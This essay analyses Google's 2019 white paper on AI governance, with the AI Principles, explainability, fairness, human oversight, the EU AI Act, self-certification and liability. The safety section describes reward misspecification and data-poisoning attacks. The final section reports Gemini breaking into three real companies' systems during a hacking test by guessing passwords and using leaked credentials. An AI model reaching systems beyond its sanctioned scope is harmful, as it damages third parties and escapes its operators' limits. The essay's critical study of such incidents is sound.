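# Google's 2019 White Paper "Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance"

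## Where the paper came from and what it covers

Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* is a white paper of about 30 pages from January 2019. It covers AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards and company rules that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Google argued that existing law, together with rules that companies set for themselves, would be enough in most cases, and it named five areas where it wanted clearer guidance from governments. Seven months earlier, the company had published rules for its own AI work, the AI Principles, and much of the white paper covers the same topics from a different perspective.

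### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The AI Principles came out of a dispute over a military contract. In April 2017, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work issued a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which set up a team to bring machine learning into the Pentagon faster (Department of Defense, 2017). Pentagon staff had more incoming data than they could process, including millions of hours of video. The Department of Defense wanted software that could identify 38 classes of objects, especially for the fight against the Islamic State.

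Google signed a contract in September 2017 that let the Pentagon use the company's AI tools on drone footage, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The partnership became public in March 2018. Greig reported in *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* (2018) that by early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should "not be in the business of war". Google defended the partnership by saying the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work.

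The number of signatures later passed 4,000. The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*. The Centre reported that a dozen employees resigned; Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

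Pichai published the AI Principles six days later. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They set seven objectives for AI applications:

1. Be socially beneficial: go ahead where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income or religious belief.
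3. Be built and tested for safety, with trials in constrained environments and monitoring after release "in appropriate cases".
4. Be accountable to people, through feedback, "relevant explanations", a chance to appeal, and human direction and control.
5. Incorporate privacy design principles, such as notice, consent and control over the use of data.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.
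7. Be made available for uses that accord with the other principles, judged by a technology's main purpose, its uniqueness, its scale and Google's own part in it.

Google also listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
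- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was much less than the letter had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Despite its ban on harmful technologies, Google would still proceed with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Kelleher pointed out that nobody could tell which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", or which international norms Google had in mind. The list may not even have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in a video doesn't itself injure anyone, but it could "directly facilitate" injury if officers use the labels to choose targets.

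Google revised the text in February 2025. By May 2026 the company had a new Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan (2026) observed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff seemed to have little leverage against it.

### The paper and its readers

The paper lists no individual authors. Two of Google's policy leads announced it in a blog post on 22 January 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google: 5 AI concerns government, industry should discuss*. Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI* identified one of them as Charina Chou, Google's Global Policy Lead for Emerging Technologies, though it also spells the surname "Choi". Chou has a doctorate in nanotechnology and once worked in the White House science office, according to CNAS's biography, *Dr. Charina Chou*.

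Google addressed the paper to governments and civil society groups worldwide. Chou explained that governments had been asking what practical steps they could take, and that it was too early to say which things needed regulating. Google also complained in the paper that policymakers had so far kept the debate "high level", and wanted to move it on to "pragmatic policy ideas and implementation". It is debatable how far the paper itself did this. Biometric Update found its suggestions broader but more abstract than Microsoft's recent proposals on facial recognition.

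The paper's main claim is that "self- and co-regulatory approaches" had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use" and would remain enough "in the vast majority of instances". Google defined neither term. Self-regulation means that companies, or an industry together, set and apply their own rules. Google's AI Principles are an example, because Google wrote them, checks its projects against them, and can rewrite them. Under co-regulation, industry still writes or applies the rules, but a public authority supervises. One of the paper's proposals fits that description. Companies would award a safety mark based on their own assessment, and sector regulators could still demand documents and run checks.

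Someone who thinks voluntary codes are worthless might still accept supervised self-assessment, so Google made its position less clear and harder to judge by conflating the two.

Both were meant to work within existing law. Google listed medical regulation, product liability and negligence, privacy and equality law, and copyright as rules that already applied to AI. In the launch post, *Engaging policy stakeholders on issues in AI governance*, Google gave the example of medical devices, which it thought should remain under device regulations whether or not they contain AI.

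Google saw a risk that waiting too long could lead countries to produce a patchwork of rules that slowed development, or to push ahead with a controversial use because others were doing so. It proposed international norms, though "self-regulatory or co-regulatory" ones, followed in the longer term by global standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

### What Google asked governments to do

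Each of the five areas has a chapter, and a summary near the front lists twelve suggested actions. Explainability is the extent to which people can learn, in terms they can use, why an AI system gave a certain output. A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an otherwise automated decision. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. The comparison with the 2018 objectives in the right-hand column below is not Google's.

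| Area | Actions suggested to governments | Matching objective in the AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability standards | Collect examples of good explanations, with comments on what makes them good. Give guidelines for hypothetical cases, so that companies can weigh the benefits of complex systems against the demands of explaining them. Describe minimum standards for different sectors and uses. | 4, accountability to people |
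| Fairness appraisal | Set out frameworks for balancing competing goals and definitions of fairness. Clarify which factors should take priority in some common hypothetical situations. | 2, avoiding unfair bias |
| Safety considerations | Outline the workflows and documents that would show due diligence in safety checks for a given use. Establish certification marks for services that pass specified tests for critical applications. | 3, safety |
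| Human-AI collaboration | Determine which decisions need a meaningful human in the loop. Assess different ways for people to review and supervise AI systems. | 4, accountability to people |
| Liability frameworks | Evaluate weaknesses in existing liability rules and explore extra rules for specific high-risk uses. Consider safe harbours and liability caps in sectors where the law might discourage useful innovation. Explore insurance where ordinary liability rules do not work. | None |

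Few of these proposals would bind anyone, and most are requests for officials to collect, clarify, assess or explore something. The closest to rules are the minimum standards for explanations, the certification marks and the list of decisions that require human involvement. Safe harbours and liability caps would presumably require legislation, but that legislation would limit companies' legal exposure.

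### From commitments to questions

The 2019 paper mentions Google's AI Principles only once, where Google explains why it had not offered a general facial recognition service for other developers to build on. Google listed the paper among the year's work in *Responsible AI*, its one-year update on the principles, and said it supported "smart regulation tailored to specific sectors and use cases".

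"Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance" can be read as turning commitments Google made about itself in 2018 into questions for governments, although Google never described the paper that way. In 2018 Google wrote that it would "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people". In the 2019 paper, it wanted governments and civil society to help decide what counts as unjust, for example, whether a lender should give loans at the same rate to two groups that repay at different rates, or in proportion to each group's repayment. Google had also promised "appropriate human direction and control" of its systems, and in 2019 it suggested that governments determine when a decision must involve a person.

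The accountability objective depends heavily on the word "appropriate", and a company cannot apply such a promise until somebody decides what is appropriate. On a generous reading, Google had reason to think it should not decide this, at least not alone. That seems right for fairness, where people disagree about values and one company's choice would reach users in many countries. It is less convincing for safety. The paper describes eight protective mechanisms that Google had already built into the AI that cools its data centres, and Google probably knew more than governments did about what counts as a careful check of such a system.

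Google's earlier promises, the AI Principles, stayed in force after the 2019 paper. The paper repeats the factors in their last objective (a technology's purpose, its uniqueness and Google's own involvement) as tests that Google applies before it shares research.

Of the areas the white paper covers, only liability has no counterpart in Google's 2018 AI Principles. The Principles give people a chance to offer feedback and to appeal, but they don't address who pays when a system does harm.

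Privacy had its own objective in Google's 2018 AI Principles but is not one of the areas in the 2019 white paper. It comes up only in passing, as when Google observes that privacy and discrimination laws can make it hard to infer people's race in order to test a system for racial bias. Google gave no reason for leaving it out. It may have done so because privacy law already existed and could serve as a starting point for disputes, as the paper notes, though the same is true of product liability, which got a whole chapter. Google was still interested in privacy. In June 2019 it sent comments to the US standards agency NIST, *Request for Information (RFI): Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), in which it named fairness, explainability, privacy and security as four areas where AI needs particular thought.

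None of the white paper's five areas covers military AI, the issue that had set off the whole process, or the applications that Google had pledged in 2018 not to pursue. Google mentioned new kinds of weapon and AI-powered surveillance only on the closing page, as "contentious uses" on which it planned to share its views "in the near future". It said there that it was up to government to decide how society should employ them.

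### Five precedents

Before discussing the paper's five areas, Google reviewed how the world had handled other technologies that raised ethical questions. Genetic engineering is the only clear case of self-regulation among them. In the 1970s, researchers themselves raised concerns about it, and at a meeting at Asilomar they agreed to restrict their experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. AI researchers later adopted the approach and the name for the Asilomar AI principles of 2017.

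The other four ended in law or treaty. After doctors showed in 1978 that human in vitro fertilisation worked, governments barred research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. According to Google, the US did so first, followed by the UK, the rest of Europe, Japan and India. For nuclear technology, Google credited national guidelines and non-proliferation agreements. For space, it cited the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 107 countries had ratified and which shaped national laws on matters such as keeping other planets free of organisms from Earth. Google thought AI was "arguably" where space exploration had stood in 1958, when the United Nations formed its committee on the subject. The treaty came nine years later, so on the same schedule a treaty on AI would come in about 2028.

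Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, fit the paper's argument worst, because the law dealt with them long before the profession had a code. The chemicals, which manufacturers began making in the 1920s for coolants, plastics, pesticides and adhesives, turned out to be toxic pollutants. The US banned their production in 1978, and an international convention followed in 2001. Google also cited the ethical guidelines that chemists drew up at The Hague, but those date from 2015, 37 years after the American ban.

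All this fits poorly with a preference for self-regulation. Google could reply that the examples concern extreme dangers, and that it too wanted governments to decide the most contentious uses of AI. It also warned that no earlier technology is directly comparable, because AI has so many applications and is so easy to obtain. That is a fair point, since embryos and reactors are much easier to track than software. But the same breadth makes voluntary norms hard to enforce too, as Google admitted. And if the precedents bear only on the rare dangerous cases, they don't support the claim about the "vast majority". Google gave no example of an ordinary, widely used technology that companies had controlled through their own rules, which it would have needed to support that claim.

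## Explanations, fairness and human review of decisions

Explainability, fairness and human-AI collaboration all concern decisions that AI systems make, or help make, about individual people. They overlap a good deal in practice. Someone refused a bank loan may want to know why, whether other groups get the same treatment, and whether a person looked at the application.

### What counts as a reasonable explanation

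Google began its chapter on explainability by comparing AI with human experts. An oncologist may struggle to explain why they think a patient's cancer has come back. An AI system could at least provide biomarker levels and old scans from 100 similar patients, even if nobody can fully follow how it used them to estimate an 80% chance of cancer. Google wanted regulators to keep in mind how well people can explain their own decisions, and offered four questions for deciding how much explanation is reasonable in a given case.

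The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. A person who wants to contest a decision needs plain language, even though it is somewhat less precise. Staff at a certification body need technical detail on how reliably the system works in general. An accident investigator may only want the immediate cause, for example that a house was cold because the heating was off. The person who lives there may find it more useful to hear that they chose the money-saving setting, which turns the heating off when they go out.

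The timing and setting of an explanation matter. An explanation on a shared television screen can reveal things the user would rather keep private, so Google suggested giving a general version on the screen and the details later as text. Explaining some decisions afterwards, on request, is also easier than explaining every decision immediately.

Google contrasted a system that allocates restaurant tables with one that informs parole hearings. An unhappy diner can ask for another table or go elsewhere, but a prisoner has no such alternatives and has a harder time contesting the outcome.

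Google thought that experts with enough time can usually get some idea of how a complex system works, but that doing so at scale will "seldom be economically viable". It worried that strict requirements for explanations could keep life-saving systems off the market.

The cost question is the easiest for a company to abuse, because the company usually knows much more about the cost than the regulator or the customer. Google proposed no way for outsiders to check a claim that an explanation would be too expensive.

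To address this case-by-case judgement, Google proposed a scale of explanations that governments and others could use to set a minimum for each sector and application. Google didn't draw up the scale, but it gave two criteria for placing a system on it: how bad an error would be, and how easily people can avoid the automated decision. Film recommendations would presumably be near the bottom and parole near the top. Loans are harder to place because a wrong refusal rarely threatens anyone's life, but applicants can't easily avoid automated decisions if every lender uses similar software.

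Google also compared AI to air travel, where passengers don't expect the airline to explain why an algorithm chose a particular flight path. This isn't a very good analogy for loans or parole, because passengers and the airline both want the plane to arrive safely, and passengers rarely have a reason to contest the route.

Where no adequate explanation is feasible, "for technical or commercial reasons", Google recommended a combination of substitutes:

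- **Flagging:** users report outputs that look wrong, or experts earn a reward for each problem they find.
- **Appeal:** people can contest an outcome, preferably by talking to someone who can review it.
- **Adversarial testing:** a team tries to break the system, for instance by feeding it unusual cases.
- **Audit:** internal or, "in some select instances", external reviewers check the documents, or run many inputs through the system and look for errors or worse results for marginalised groups.

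Testing and audits can show that a system works well overall, but not whether it went wrong in a particular applicant's case. An appeal could show that, but an applicant who doesn't know why a bank refused them won't know what to dispute. Google recognised that appeals matter most where there is no explanation, but added that manual review would not always be "technically and financially" possible either. A company could therefore cite cost to deny an applicant both an explanation and a human review.

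Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, wanted "hard laws" on explanations instead. The disagreement was more about whether companies should have a choice than about technique. Google itself cited a paper by Wachter and colleagues on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if they had earned $2,500 a week instead of $2,400. That gives the applicant something to check or work towards, and the bank doesn't have to explain how its model works. Such explanations weaken the argument about cost, at least for decisions that depend on a modest number of known facts.

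### The right to an explanation in EU law

The European Union has since passed a narrow law of the kind Wachter wanted, but people can't use it yet. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI across the whole economy and applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Other systems count as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

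The Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The current schedule, with dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, is as follows.

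| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; AI literacy for staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties and Article 86 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including Article 14 |
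| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in the products under Annex I |

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, not the company that built the system.

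Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the July 2026 law did not postpone it. But it only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. When the Commission proposed the delay, it explained in slides that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. Member states received the slides with the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds. As of December 2026, a rejected borrower must wait another year to use the Act's right to an explanation.

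In the meantime, people can use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI output.

Much of Article 86 of the EU AI Act fits Google's 2019 advice. It covers serious decisions, not film recommendations, and people get the explanation on request. The deployer has to explain the decision and the system's role in it, which need not involve the mathematics. The main difference is that Article 86 has no general exception for explanations that a company finds too expensive, though it allows for exceptions in other EU or national laws.

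The right's usefulness will depend on what counts as "meaningful". Loans should be among the first tests, since the trade association Leaseurope notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The European consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Google had similarly written that a technically correct account of the mathematics might not be a "good" explanation if a person couldn't use it to challenge the result.

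### Two ways to lend fairly

Even a full explanation doesn't settle whether a decision was fair. In lending, for example, Google asks whether to approve two groups at equal rates or in line with each group's repayment rate, and that question is hard to answer.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans of the same size. In group A 80 would repay, and in group B 50 would. A lender with a perfect predictor approves exactly those people, so it refuses nobody who would have repaid, and no borrower defaults. But someone from group A is much more likely to get a loan than someone from group B.

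Now suppose the lender still makes 130 loans but gives 65 to each group. It has to refuse 15 people in A who would have repaid. Only 50 applicants in B would repay, so the other 15 loans in that group go to people who will default.

Changing the number of approvals doesn't reduce the total number of mistakes. If the lender approves *n* people in each group, with *n* anywhere from 50 to 80, it refuses 80 − *n* good applicants in A and makes *n* − 50 bad loans in B, which always adds up to 30 mistakes. At *n* = 50 they are all refusals, at *n* = 80 they are all defaults, and outside that range the total is higher. The lender can only choose who bears the losses, and the borrowers in B may bear some of them too, since a default can damage their finances.

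Researchers call equal approval rates "demographic parity". Under another definition, "equal odds", people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default. The perfect predictor meets only the second definition. Equal approval at 65 meets only the first, because it accepts all the good applicants in B but 81% of those in A, and 30% of the bad risks in B but none in A. If repayment rates differ, a lender can satisfy both definitions only by approving good and bad risks at the same rate, as a lottery would. Google had released software for training models to meet either definition, but people still have to decide which one a lender should aim for.

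Equal approval may not be as bad as it looks from these numbers. Group B's repayment rate might be low because of past discrimination, in which case lending based on repayment alone could keep the group poor. Google raised this concern when it asked whether to give an opportunity to everyone who qualifies, or to equal numbers from different groups "so as to avoid reinforcing historical disadvantage". Real lenders also don't have perfect predictors. They never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, so the figure of 50 would be a guess.

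A developer has to choose a definition of fairness before building the system, so Google wanted governments to rank the competing goals. Google also asked how finely to divide people into groups, and how far an algorithm should consider gender, race, age or income. It did not want precise metrics yet. It suggested that governments start by explaining the trade-offs they make in their own decisions, for example in welfare and criminal justice, and expected the answers to differ between cultures.

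That is a sensible request, but governments have been slow to answer it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. Companies therefore still have to make the choice that Google hoped to share.

Whichever definition of fairness a lender picks, it can't check the results without knowing who belongs to which group. If it records only income and address, it may not know that it approves 80% of one ethnic group and 50% of another. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this, because an address can be a rough stand-in for race. Google therefore complained about laws that make it hard to infer race, and thought that a ban on inferring gender could also make it harder to produce gender-neutral results. One risk is that a company that infers its customers' race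 for a test could use the information for something else.

The EU has moved some way towards Google's view. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, though only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the new provision does not require these companies to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so once the postponed rules apply.

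### What a human reviewer can catch

Many people would feel better about a loan decision if a bank employee had the final say. How useful that is depends on what the employee knows and can do. Google offered "initial thoughts" on this as three four-level scales for the operator of an AI system.

| Level | Awareness | Input | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows the system's purpose and can see what goes in and comes out | Cannot alter or add to the inputs | None |
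| 1 | Understands in general how it works and what commonly causes mistakes | Can adjust the initial inputs, with guidance on when to do so | Can choose beforehand whether to use the system |
| 2 | Understands it in detail, with expert training and monitoring tools | Also learns which factors influence the result most | Can also reject an output |
| 3 | Can also investigate individual cases | Can also change how much each factor counts | Can also set limits, such as never refusing a loyal customer's small return |

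The scales are useful because "human in the loop" could describe almost any row. A loan officer with level 2 control and level 0 awareness can overrule the system but has little idea when to.

Google also suggested "red-line areas" where meaningful human involvement should be mandatory, including judgments of criminal guilt and certain life-altering medical decisions. It added that courts should never leave the final verdict or the form of punishment to an AI system, even one shown to reduce bias. For other sensitive cases, it proposed considering whether the decision materially affects someone's life, whether it takes away a benefit they already have, how far they can contest it, and whether it involves human rights or the foundations of society. Its example of the last was a recount in a close election, which officials often do by hand.

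Google listed credit, housing and education among the decisions that materially affect a person's life, but it did not rule out automating them. It thought that deciding every such case manually would be too slow. Under its proposal, a bank could leave most loan decisions to software as long as it had a "detailed protocol" for them.

The red lines are based on dignity and legitimacy, and would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a judge. Google was much more doubtful about the more common argument that a person will catch the machine's errors, which it called a "fallacy" "in many instances", for two reasons. Companies can seldom afford to have a person check everything, so people see only the cases in which the system's confidence is low. People who work with a usually reliable system also tend to stop questioning it, which is known as automation bias.

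As an example of the first problem, a system might produce 10,000 outputs, of which staff review the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If 1% of the other 9,000 are wrong, 90 errors go through unreviewed, however good the reviewers are.

The review still has value. If 200 of the 1,000 uncertain outputs are wrong and the reviewers correct 160 of them, they remove more than half of the 290 total errors with a tenth of the work of checking everything. If they catch only 100 because of automation bias, 190 errors remain. The company could also check 500 of the confident outputs at random. It would expect to find about five errors, which would give it a rough estimate of the error rate among confident outputs but leave about 85 errors uncorrected.

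Human review at YouTube, which Google owns, has a similar gap, because staff review videos that software or users have flagged. Between July and September 2018 YouTube removed 7.8 million videos, 81% of which its AI had flagged first. These figures count only removals, so they don't show how many harmful videos went unflagged.

To reduce automation bias, Google suggested that companies hide the system's recommendation until reviewers have reached their own view, set a quota of outputs they must query, or pay them for finding errors. It also advised against punishing false alarms, since reviewers who lose time or reputation over them will raise fewer. Google repeated its warning about relying on human oversight in its later *Recommendations for Regulating AI*.

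Medicine provides some of the best recent evidence, and it is more encouraging than Google's warning might suggest. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. That would mean finding 67 more of every 1,000 women with cancer at screening.

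In that trial the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software directed human attention, much as in the example with 10,000 outputs, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial shows that people and AI together can do better than people alone, which Google had also thought possible. It is weaker evidence on whether radiologists work as a fail-safe, because no group of women had AI screening without a radiologist, so there is no way to tell how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

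Relying on AI may also erode people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, the drop matches what Google predicted in 2019, when it advised varying the tasks of people and machines so that people keep the skill and confidence to question an output.

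### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. This is close to level 2 on Google's scales. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names.

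People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 doesn't mention any of Google's remedies, such as hiding the recommendation at first. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of just requiring awareness. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to check each output, so a company might comply with it and still miss the 90 errors in the example above.

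Google and the EU also differ on switching systems off. Google thought consumers should always be able to avoid an AI service. But before a business shuts down a system that others depend on, such as a monitoring system that prevents accidents, Google thought it should have a backup and a clear approval process that includes consulting the people affected. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The two positions are compatible if the provider plans the safe state well, but the button would not serve its purpose if the overseer had to wait an hour for approval to use it.

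Article 14 does not list decisions that a person must make, so it has no close equivalent to Google's red lines. The nearest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

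## Safety checks and liability for harm

Having two people confirm a face match catches errors just before somebody acts on them. Google's safety chapter is mostly about catching errors earlier, while developers are designing and testing a system. Its liability chapter is about who pays for the harm caused by errors that nobody catches.

### Accidents and attacks

Google sorted safety problems into accidents and attacks. Developers give most AI systems a measurable goal, and some accidents happen because the goal doesn't quite match what they want. If a company tells a cleaning robot to remove visible dirt as fast as possible, the robot may hide the dirt under the carpet or throw away anything that looks dirty. Some mismatch is hard to avoid, because developers often can't measure what they care about and have to use a proxy.

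An AI system may also try things that no person would consider. This often leads to better solutions, but a robot barista told to deliver coffee as fast as possible might throw the cup. Google advised developers to start in simulation, where they can watch for such behaviour and add limits before anyone gets hurt. Other accidents come from training data that are outdated or omit something important. Google gave no example of this, but software trained on images from one make of scanner might do badly at a hospital that uses another.

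In a data-poisoning attack, someone feeds a system false examples so that it learns the wrong thing. Google thought the risk was greatest for systems that keep learning while in use, and lower for those whose developers freeze the model before release. But a frozen model can't learn from new examples as the world changes, a cause of accidents Google had just warned about. Developers have to retrain it from time to time and check the new data, but Google didn't discuss how often.

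Google also asked whether anyone had tried to fool the system on purpose. A team can play the attacker, or developers can use one neural network to generate deceptive inputs and a second to detect them. They can then fix the weaknesses they find, or at least monitor them. Google accepted that "no system will be perfect" and wanted precautions in proportion to the possible damage. It thought a company might have to hold a product back if the danger was severe and nobody had a reliable defence.

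### Eight safeguards in a data centre

The paper's example of good practice is the AI that controls cooling in Google's own data centres. The system estimates its confidence in each action it recommends, such as switching off several pumps to save electricity, and carries out only those with high confidence. Two layers of verification then check the action. The AI runs in the cloud, so it stays in constant communication with the equipment on site.

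Once the pumps are off, the system continuously checks that conditions stay within the safety constraints. If they don't, it automatically and smoothly transfers control to a neutral state so that the equipment doesn't undergo a sudden change. Ordinary rules and heuristics can run the cooling without the AI. A human operator can override the AI at any time.

None of this requires anyone to know why the AI chose those pumps. The safeguards would also limit the damage from a badly chosen goal, because the safety constraints are separate from the goal of saving energy. It is less clear that they would protect against attackers, because none of the eight tests whether someone can fool the system.

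Cooling is also an unusually easy case for safety checks, because sensors can show within minutes that a room is getting too hot, and engineers already know how to cool it without AI. But when software that reads medical scans misses a tumour, the error may not be discovered for a year, and by then there is no neutral state to return to.

### A safety mark that makers award themselves

Few companies can be expected to design their own safeguards this carefully without some outside pressure. Google proposed a certification mark, for sectors that didn't already have one, which would work roughly as follows:

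1. Researchers from government, companies and universities agree on the checks and documents that show due diligence for a particular use, as airlines have for maintenance.
2. Governments and industry set the tests a product must pass, ideally in line with international standards.
3. The maker runs the tests and awards itself the mark. Medical devices and similar products would keep their stricter procedures.
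4. If concerns arise later, the sector's existing regulator can demand the documents and carry out its own checks.

Google's example was a smart lock that recognises people biometrically. The maker would test it on a "representative, randomized dataset", and the lock would have to exceed a set level of accuracy. For robots, Google suggested limits on how far their actions could depart from default settings without the user's explicit consent.

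How well a safety standard protects people depends heavily on the details of the test. Suppose the standard allows the lock to admit the wrong person in 1% of attempts, and the maker tests 10,000 attempts. In 500 of these, the people come from a minority for whom the lock fails 10% of the time, which makes 50 errors. In the other 9,500 it fails 0.4% of the time, which makes 38. The lock passes with 88 errors, or 0.88%, even though its error rate is 25 times as high for the minority. This is easy to miss in a representative sample, because small groups have little effect on the average. A test of average accuracy would also leave out deliberate attacks, such as a burglar holding up a photograph of the owner, which is the kind of attack Google had told developers to test for.

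Google also wanted whoever sets the threshold to consider the harm of *not* using AI, since people make mistakes too. Given the results of the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, a regulator who delayed that kind of AI support for a year would do harm. Google thought lower accuracy than a person's might be acceptable where errors do little damage, while other uses might require AI to perform significantly better than people. In its later recommendations on regulation, Google asked for "parity in expectations" between AI and other systems.

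This seems right but incomplete, because equal error rates don't always mean equal risk. Different doctors make different mistakes, whereas a fault in one widely used program can recur in every hospital that runs it. The program's maker will often also be the main source of information about its benefits, so a regulator needs some way to check them.

The EU's AI Act adopts a scheme close to Google's. Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for hiring and credit, assess their own compliance. Providers of high-risk biometric systems can do the same only if they fully apply recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves an outside assessor. Article 48 requires the provider to apply the CE marking, which Google had used as its model.

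The main difference is that the mark's requirements are law, that providers must keep monitoring their systems after sale, and that national authorities can investigate without waiting for a complaint, order a recall or impose fines. The EU has postponed these rules, so there is no record yet of how well they work. Google's smart lock would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, because the biometric category excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity. However, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 lists smart door locks, and it will let their makers assess themselves only if they apply recognised standards.

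Self-assessment is attractive because regulators couldn't examine every AI product before sale. It works best where failures are visible. If a kettle gives people electric shocks, they notice and complain. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant sees only a rejection, so the "concerns" that would bring in a regulator may never arise. Software also changes after testing much more often than a kettle does.

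Outside assessment doesn't guarantee safety either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which sold CE-marked breast implants until 2010, was secretly filling them with industrial silicone even though an outside body had audited it. An unannounced inspection of the implants would have been more useful than another review of the paperwork.

### Gemini's unplanned break-ins

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking abilities. The security firm Irregular ran the test, in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and Irregular had mistakenly left internet access available. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system. For the other two, it found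 login details in a public repository.

Irregular told the AI companies concerned in late July. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, and confirmed the break-ins on 18 September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the websites were part of the test. "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," she said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Google also said the companies had suffered no damage and that it had made sure they knew.

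Google explained its silence by saying that "the model acted appropriately", as quoted by Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Kerns attributed the episode to human error, and Irregular was indeed responsible for the faulty set-up. Gemini deserves credit for stopping, apparently without retrieving anything, but it had already got in. In the cooling system, a second layer checks each action before it takes effect. A comparable check, such as a list of addresses that Gemini was allowed to contact, would have blocked the first login attempt.

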